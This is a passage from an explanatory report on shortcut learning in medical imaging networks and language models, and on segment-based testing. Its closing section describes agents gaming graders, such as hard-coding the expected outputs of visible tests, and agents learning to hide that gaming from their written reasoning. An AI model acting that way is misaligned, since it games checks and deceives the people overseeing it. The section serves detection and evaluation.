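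The AUC fell from 0.992 on familiar data to 0.76 on the other dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 when the datasets were swapped. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues seem to mean this when they write that half of the performance was lost. A 2021 news release from the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked, states that accuracy fell by half, which makes the drop sound larger than it was.

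DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer because all of it came from one region. They also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The published figures might have shown unusually clear cases, while some Spanish patients, diagnosed by laboratory tests, might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

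Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. For the positive X-ray, the probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. No random patch lowered it as much, but other features of the image still led the network to predict COVID-19.

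The model also used the position of the shoulders as a cue, because they tended to be higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, the estimated probability rose from about 0.0013% to 0.8%. That increase wouldn't change the diagnosis by itself, but several cues of this size together could.

### When the new hospitals share the cue

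A test at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of at least 0.949 even on a dataset they had not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both the training and test data, a network could use sex to improve its score on both.

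The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but it depends on how much of the remaining performance came from shared cues, which they did not measure.

A shared cue raises the outside score only if it is linked to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets, but the link was reversed for the direction of the beam. In the first dataset, the beam entered from the front in 26% of X-rays from the COVID-19 collection and 40% of those from NIH. In the Spanish data, the figures were 58.1% for patients with COVID-19 and 4.7% for the others. A network that relied on the beam's direction would therefore have done worse on the other dataset. A tester who suspects a cue should compare how it relates to the diagnosis at both sites before trusting the outside score.

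Researchers can't always trace a drop in performance to a cue. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a later network whose AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on a larger, more recent one. The researchers considered the date of the X-rays, vaccination, age, sex and severity of disease, but could conclude only that the network may generalise poorly.

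### Hip fractures and hospital routines

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. About 3% showed a fracture. The records also gave each patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen. Another 14 variables described how the hospital had handled the case, including the scanner, department, technician and whether a doctor had marked the request as a priority.

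Models using features from a standard image network could predict each of these variables from the X-ray better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for the fracture itself. Most of the variables were also linked to fractures. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image alone.

To test whether the fracture model relied on these links, the researchers kept all 207 fractures in the test set and changed the comparison patients. They matched each fracture with the most similar X-ray without one, first by age and sex, then by all the patient's traits, and finally by the hospital variables as well. A model that recognises broken bones should do about equally well on all of these test sets.

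| How the researchers chose the X-rays without fractures | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Similar in all patient traits | 416 | 0.67 |
| Similar in patient traits and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. An auditor who had balanced only age and sex would have seen almost no change and might have declared the model sound.

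Matching could make any detector look worse, because it makes the patients without fractures more like those with them. Badgeley and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This suggests that matching does not necessarily lower a detector's performance, although the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on.

The two systems differed in several ways that could explain the result. The Adelaide detector had about twice as many training examples, and 12% of them showed fractures. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The New York model received the whole X-ray at 299 × 299 pixels, and its developers had labelled the fractures automatically from doctors' notes.

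The New York model may also have received little information about the fractures themselves. Badgeley and colleagues took features from a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced them to the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays, and fitted a simple classifier to those. The scanner explained 59% of the variation in the combination that varied most, and it was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This process could easily remove a hairline crack but keep the differences between scanners. The study is strong evidence that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 without recognising fractures, but it doesn't show that fracture detectors usually work this way.

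### Surgical ink and scale bars

Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If ink appears beside melanomas more often than beside harmless moles in a training set, a network can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

*Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Fink and Toberer, 2019) tested how ink markings on the skin affect a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The test included 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and its false-positive rate rose by about 40 percentage points, so it labelled roughly 40 more benign moles as cancer. Heatmaps linked the false alarms to the ink.

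The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common beside the melanomas in the network's training data. The practical problem remains even if that explanation is wrong, and they recommend keeping ink out of images meant for such a network.

Rulers can have a similar effect. Pavlak and colleagues found them among the highest-ranked cues in their audit of the HAM10000 skin images. In a later experiment, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars to images of skin lesions. The melanoma detection network they tested had an AUC of 0.953 without the scale bars. Four of the scale bars cut its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classified as benign, to between 0% and 43.9%.

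Only two of the scale bars significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two others must therefore have caused many false alarms while leaving the ranking of the lesions largely unchanged, so checking only the AUC would have missed much of the damage.

The share of melanomas that the network found did not change significantly, ranging from 87% to 95.7%. These percentages fit 20 to 22 melanomas out of 23, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Unlike the chest-drain classifier, which missed collapsed lungs when the drain was absent, the skin network did well without scale bars and failed when someone added one to a picture of a harmless mole.

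These tests don't show how often the failure would occur in a clinic, which depends on how many benign lesions have ink or a ruler beside them.

### Tumour biomarkers

Pathologists routinely examine stained slices of a tumour under a microscope. Many treatment decisions also depend on biomarkers, such as a gene mutation, and detecting these usually requires a separate molecular test. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict biomarkers from the slides alone, which would be faster and cheaper than the molecular test.

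In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such networks using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They found that many biomarkers tend either to occur together or to occur separately, and that biomarkers are also linked to features such as tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. A network can therefore predict one biomarker by recognising another.

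Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of DNA changes that appears when cells can't repair copying errors. A network that recognises MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without having learned what they look like.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have MSI. BRAF is mutated in 60 of these and in 40 of the other 850. A network that predicts a mutation whenever a tumour has MSI will find 60 of the 100 mutations and correctly classify 810 of the 900 tumours without one. Its AUC is the average of 60% and 90%, or 0.75.

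| Tumours | BRAF mutated | BRAF normal | AUC of the MSI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 60 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 810 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 0.75 |

Within each row, the network makes the same prediction for every tumour, so its AUC is 0.5. It also wrongly predicts a mutation in 90 of the 150 patients with MSI and misses all 40 mutations in the other patients.

Dawood and colleagues used the same kind of split on real networks. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026), they grouped patients by linked biomarkers, grade and number of mutations in the tumour, and performance within the groups often dropped substantially. For example, networks that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer did worse when the researchers separated the tumours by linked molecular features. A University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk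 “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports similar falls among high-grade breast cancers and tumours with MSI.

The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the grade assigned by a pathologist. The University of Warwick reports that the networks were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, while grade alone was about 75% accurate. Comparing the networks only with guessing would have made them seem much more useful than they were.

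A drop in performance within a group of similar tumours doesn't always mean that a network has learned the wrong thing. If a mutation makes a tumour grow in a more disordered way, a higher grade is one of the mutation's effects, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the real signal. The label correction in G-AUDIT has the same problem, since it requires someone to know which variable affects which. The problem matters less when the network is compared with grade alone, because a hospital that already has the grade gains only what the network adds to it.

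The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories define MSI by several tests, which can disagree about the same tumour. Some apparent model errors may therefore be disagreements between the tests used to label tumours.

The COVID-19 networks and the biomarker networks need different checks. The COVID-19 cues came from how researchers had assembled the data, so X-rays from other hospitals could expose them. But MSI and BRAF mutations occur together in patients everywhere, so a new hospital's data may have the same correlation, and a network that relies on it could pass an external test. Testers can see the failure only when they separate the tumours by both biomarkers.

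### Failures in tests and harm to patients

All four sets of results come from existing records or from experiments on images. None of the studies followed patients whose doctors had acted on a model's answer, so none documents harm to a patient. The same is true of the chest-drain findings and of Zech and colleagues' tests of pneumonia networks across hospitals.

Some of these systems came closer to clinical use than others. The skin network already had approval as a medical device when Winkler and colleagues tested it, so doctors could have been using it on marked skin. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues had in mind, but it is unclear whether they used it for treatment or only research. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19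 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. The New York fracture model was built for research, and its developers had simplified the training to save time.

The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that these systems are safe, since few researchers have looked for harm. Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, reviewed 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics and found that most of the evidence came from retrospective studies of images. Few studies measured how a system affected care as it happened.

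Harm from a shortcut would also be hard to recognise in a clinic. If a model misses a fracture and a doctor then wrongly clears the patient, the hospital may eventually discover the fracture but would have little reason to connect the mistake with the scanner. To make that connection, someone would have to record the model's answers and later compare its errors across scanners, departments and types of patient.

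### When a correlated cue is useful

Many of these cues arguably contain real medical information. Doctors mark a request as a priority because they suspect something serious, and older patients do break their hips more often. A model meant to predict fractures would do worse if it ignored such cues. In the New York data, combining the image with the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.91.

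Researchers who study shortcuts accept part of this argument. DeGrave describes a model that judges a patient to be elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, and calls this shortcut "not wrong per se". Badgeley and colleagues write that a system acting entirely on its own can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows it uses them. Dawood and colleagues think biomarker networks could help with triage if doctors are cautious.

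The objection is much weaker when a doctor combines the model's output with other evidence, because the doctor may count the same clue twice. Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture, and that a recent fall triples the odds. A doctor who knows about the fall should estimate the risk at about 8.5%. If the model also triples the odds, but only because it detected signs of the fall in the X-ray, its output adds no information about the bone. A doctor who treats that output as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine and estimate the risk at about 22%.

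Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with a formula that combined the image model's prediction with the other variables as if they were independent. The formula's AUC was 0.84 when it used the patient's traits, versus 0.86 for a model trained on all the data together. Adding the hospital variables raised these to 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but the AUC measures only ranking, and counting a clue twice can make the estimated risks far too high while hardly changing the ranking. The simulation also involved no real doctors, who might discount the model's prediction or trust it too much.

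A useful correlation can also fail for the patients whose cases are hardest to decide. The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts* quotes Dawood and colleagues' reply to the argument that a high AUC is enough. MSI and BRAF mutations call for different treatments, so a network that confuses them could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. In the example of 1,000 tumours, the MSI rule would be wrong for most of the patients it flagged, even if the correlation were stable.

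Hospital variables can also change suddenly. A department can buy a new scanner or change the rules for urgent requests without anyone thinking to retest the fracture model. The link between age and fractures is less likely to change suddenly, so it is safer for the model to rely on age than on the scanner.

Using a correlated cue is easiest to justify when a system works without a doctor's interpretation, the correlation is stable where the system is used, and someone checks it regularly. Even then, the developers should give the model the variable as an explicit input instead of letting it infer the variable from the image. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that a model could report separately how much each variable adds to the estimated risk. If the model raised a woman's estimated risk because she was past menopause, her doctor could lower the estimate on learning that she was taking hormone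 replacement therapy.

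## Shortcuts and segment analysis in language models

An early, clear case of a shortcut in language models came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. In 2019, the best models did well on the standard tests, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that the models were partly checking whether the two sentences shared the same words.

The training data favored this shortcut. In MultiNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, the label was entailment in 2,158 cases and something else in 261. These pairs make up 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples. On a test set with the same mix, a model that got every exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

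### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built to expose the exceptions. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. In some pairs the words are rearranged, so the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" comes with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". In others the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the rest it is a complete clause, such as "The actor slept" from a premise that begins "If the actor slept". Half of the pairs are aligned examples, in which the premise entails the hypothesis, and half are conflicting examples like these three, in which it does not.

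After training on MultiNLI, BERT, a language model from Google, got 84% right on the ordinary test. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, where guessing would get 50%.

| Hypothesis | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, though the six figures average about 55%, which is close to what guessing would produce. Three older models scored between 67% and 77% on the ordinary test and no more than 11% on any of the conflicting sets.

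The sentences aren't too hard for people. Crowd workers got 75% of the aligned pairs and 77% of the conflicting pairs right, so shared words didn't account for their mistakes. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the constructions the test needed, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause of the models' errors.

Adding 30,000 new examples built from the same templates raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in all six cells, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed. But when the researchers left some templates out of the added data, the repair sometimes created a new shortcut. BERT had originally classified every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" correctly. After training on added data in which all the passive sentences had the opposite label, it got every such pair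 wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

### Later models on the same sentences

In the *UNMASK* experiments, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more extensive training, got 74.5% of HANS right, and BERT got 52.4%. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, then tested chat models with no specific training for this task. The table gives their accuracy without worked examples in the prompt, rounded to whole percentages (aligned / conflicting).

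| Model | Ordinary test | Rearranged | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 70% / 84% | 59% / 58% | 68% / 40% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 58% | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |

GPT-4 no longer had trouble with rearranged words, but it still scored about 20 points lower on the conflicting examples of the other two kinds.

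These results depended heavily on the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues added three worked examples, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored at least 99.6% on the aligned sets and at most 3.6% on the conflicting ones, a more extreme pattern than BERT's. ChatGLM3-6B, a smaller model, scored 100% and 0%, but probably not because it relied on shared words. It got only 35.6% of the ordinary test right, about what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question when three labels are equally common. HANS scores alone can't distinguish a model that relies on shared words from one that always answers "entailment", so they need to be read alongside scores on an ordinary test.

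Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on conflicting examples from 80.0% to 94.0% for complete clauses but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% for unbroken runs. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that asking for such reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts is therefore too simple for GPT-4.

Worked examples had the opposite effect on some other models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They did poorly on HANS without an example in the prompt and much better with even one, presumably because the example showed them what kind of answer to give. A HANS score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

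### Segments defined by the prompt

McCoy and colleagues had BERT's training examples for the task, so they could count how often shared words went with each label. Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually can't check it for cues and has to guess which ones the model might have learned. The tasks are also open-ended. A request to summarise a contract has no label to compare the answer with, so a person or another model has to judge it, and a model may have shortcuts of its own.

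A tester can still control the prompt. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to answer in one word whether London or Montreal is further north. It answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong. In each case the colder city is further south, so the model may treat cold as a sign of a northern location.

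Two errors prove very little, but the tester can use them to decide which segments to build. The tester writes many questions about pairs of cities and splits the questions by whether the colder city is the northern one (aligned) or the southern one (conflicting). Both segments should use the same wording and similar differences in latitude, since a pair that differs by one degree is harder than one that differs by 20. If the errors occur almost entirely in the conflicting segment, the model is probably using climate.

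Some cues are harder to notice because they are grammatical. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies spurious correlations between the pattern of a sentence and its subject area. If most geography questions in the training data followed one pattern, a model could learn to treat that pattern as a sign of geography. Testing for this would require questions on other subjects that use the familiar pattern, and geography questions in unfamiliar patterns.

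*UNMASK* automates guessing which shortcuts a text classifier uses. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One rule might check whether a hypothesis contains "never". The program keeps the rules that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that match the rule but have a different label. If it does, another language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program measures how much the prediction changes.

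On MultiNLI, this process found ten rules, including versions of the shared-words cue. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a rule that matched "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of a particular label were ten times as high when it applied. Of 100 edits checked by hand, 94 kept the correct label. The method can't find cues that can't be written as simple rules, such as topic or tone.

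### Irrelevant words and implausible events

A tester without access to the training data can still add irrelevant text to a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of the ordinary test. These phrases are always true, so they don't change the correct answer, but they contain a negation, which is a known cue for contradiction. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

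Some of that drop may come from how odd the added text is. Accuracy still fell to 67.4% when the researchers repeated phrases such as "red is red" five times, without negation. The two tests also differ in how much text they add and where, so they don't show exactly how much the negation matters. A better control would add a single phrase of the same length, in the same place, without "not".

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models work out who did what from a sentence's structure or from what usually happens. It uses nested clauses like the one in its title and compares sentences about plausible and implausible events. A model that relies on plausibility should do worse on the implausible ones.

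On hard questions about sentences at complexity level 6, Claude got 18.0% right for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, the figures were 58.8% and 60.8%. The gap is small in both cases, so most of these errors seem to come from difficulty with the sentence structure rather than from a shortcut. On easy questions at the same level, however, thinking raised accuracy by 48.9 points on implausible sentences and 13.7 on plausible ones, which suggests that Claude had been relying on plausibility when it answered without extended thinking. Thinking does not correct this in every model, because Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences.

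These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, but the same prompts could be used to test it.

Disputed labels can also look like a shortcut in text. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the answers that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, got wrong on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In a sample where 100 people had labelled each example, they replaced the original label with the majority's. This changed 32% of the sample's MultiNLI labels and raised the model's accuracy on them from 64.0% to 69.7%.

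### Splitting by date

A language model's training data may also include the test itself, because public benchmarks end up on websites that are used for training. The model can then recognise a problem and repeat its answer. This is called contamination, and it resembles the case of the brain-scan networks that recognised individual patients. A similar remedy is to split the test by publication date and compare the model's results on problems from before its training cutoff (the date of its latest training data) with its results on later problems.

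Suppose a model takes a benchmark of 400 programming problems, each with a known date.

| Problems | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 180 of 200 (90%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Hard | 60 of 100 (60%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| All | 240 of 300 (80%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Part of the 25-point overall drop occurs because the later problems are harder on average. If two-thirds of them had been easy, as before the cutoff, the model would have scored about 68%, so the change in difficulty accounts for a little over half of the drop. The remaining 12 points are mostly due to the hard problems. The 95% Wilson intervals for the model's score on these problems are 50% to 69% before the cutoff and 24% to 48% after it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Memorised solutions could plausibly explain it, although the "hard" problems may themselves have become harder.

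Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *LiveCodeBench* from programming contest problems with known release dates. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. Its scores on problems from other contest sites stayed fairly steady over the same months. This suggests that the training data included LeetCode solutions, because a general loss of skill on newer problems would have lowered scores on all the sites.

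A date split also has limits. Developers may give only a rough training cutoff or keep training a model after it. An agent with web access can look up solutions published after the cutoff. New problems can also be close copies of old ones, so that memorised solutions still work and the score doesn't fall.

Researchers who have the training data can search it for the test items. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and searched the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appeared in the test. They compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the items without matches, and found almost no difference. For HANS, they found almost no matches. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words, and a model could learn the templates from sentences that use different nouns.

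### Finding segments with a few labels

A tester who has noticed a few similar errors often wants to find the rest of the segment without reading thousands of texts. Zhang and colleagues address this with an approach they call active slice discovery. The tester marks a few texts as inside or outside the segment, and a small classifier learns to predict membership from a language model's embeddings. The program then asks the tester to label the text about which the classifier is least certain. If the classifier gives three texts probabilities of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08 of belonging to the segment, the tester labels the one at 0.52, because that label will improve the classifier most. The classifier learns from the new label, and the cycle repeats.

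One test of this used online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, with embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. Segments such as comments about women or Christians could be identified with only a few hundred labels, probably because they share obvious words. Comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions from readers were harder to identify. The best classifier predicted whether a comment was in this segment with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier on the same embeddings needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%.

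The 85.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how many comments belong to the segment. If 80% of them lie outside it, a classifier that always answered "outside" would score 80%. Precision and recall would be more informative. The researchers also chose these segments in advance from the dataset's existing labels, so the experiment shows that people can find a known group with little effort. A tester would still have to measure whether that group has an unusual number of errors.

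### Choosing what to retest after a change

When developers change a model or its instructions, average performance can improve while performance on some kinds of task gets worse. CASPER, the program by Muse and colleagues, groups software-repair tasks by how an agent worked on them and is also designed to predict which groups a change has harmed. They tested it on four changes to a software-repair agent, using 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

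| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Segments that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New rules for submitting a solution | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even with the change that raised the average by almost 25 points, a fifth of the segments got worse. However, each segment has only 5 to 19 tasks, and Muse and colleagues counted a segment as worse if its failure rate rose at all. CASPER also builds segments in which the old version solved nearly everything or nearly nothing. A segment in which it solved everything can only stay the same or get worse. If such a segment has ten tasks, and each has a 95% chance of being solved again, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail even if the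 agent is no worse. Running the unchanged agent twice would show how many of these segments get worse by chance.

To find the harmed segments, CASPER runs only one to four tasks from each segment on the new version. It compares the failures and how the agent worked, such as how much effort it spent on testing and whether it kept editing the same file. A classifier trained on other changes then labels each segment as worse, better or unchanged. CASPER lists the segments in that order, with the largest changes in behaviour first within each label.

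Muse and colleagues measured how quickly someone working down the ranked list of segments would find the ones that got worse. Their score is the area under a curve of the share found so far, which is different from the AUC used for classifiers. Half of the segments in each test had got worse, so even a perfect order could not score above about 0.75. With four tasks per segment, CASPER scored between 0.58 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order. With one task per segment, it scored between 0.47 and 0.54.

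This is a real improvement, but random order is a weak baseline. Running four tasks from each of 52 segments takes 208 runs, over 40% of the whole test, and a tester could use those results to rank the segments by the increase in failed tasks. The researchers also report the best of 12 versions of CASPER for each change, which inflates the result. CASPER's segments show where an agent got worse, but someone still has to read the tasks to find out what they have in common.

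### Reward models that favour length or style

A shortcut in a reward model can spread to other models. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model. If people tended to prefer longer answers because they contained more information, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and the language model will then learn to write longer answers.

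*UNMASK* looked for such cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers used to test reward models. In one part, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In the part on factual accuracy, Markdown headers helped predict the label, and in the part on safety, an apologetic refusal predicted it perfectly. The analysis did not test any reward models, so it shows which cues are available but not whether reward models use them. A refusal may also be the right answer to a dangerous request, so it is a shortcut cue only if a reward model also favours refusals of harmless requests.

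The test for a length shortcut is the same as the test for a chest-drain shortcut. Suppose the better answer is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and shorter in the other 300, and a reward model picks the better answer in 665 of the 700 and 195 of the 300. Its accuracy is 86% overall, but 95% when the better answer is longer and 65% when it is shorter. This gap could also arise because short answers are harder to judge, so the tester should also pad some answers with sentences that add nothing. If the padding raises their scores, the reward model is relying on length.

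### Learned cues and gaming the grader

If a reward model favours long answers, training makes a language model more likely to write them, even if the language model has no information about how it is graded. An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the grading process, for example by finding the test file for a programming task and writing code that returns only the expected outputs. Both behaviours produce high scores without the intended skill, but they require different tests.

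To test for a learned cue, the tester changes the cue while keeping the grading the same. Testing for gaming involves keeping the task the same and changing what the agent can find out about the grading, for example by hiding some of the tests. An agent that wrote code only for the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. Segments based on prompt wording may miss gaming entirely, since the agent could game every kind of task whenever it has access to the tests.

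An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence that it gamed a test on purpose, but training can make that evidence less reliable. If developers penalise an agent for writing about ways to game its grading, it may learn to use them without mentioning them. Counting only the cases it wrote about would then overstate the improvement. To measure how often an agent games its grading, testers need to check the files it opened and the code it wrote as well as its written reasoning.
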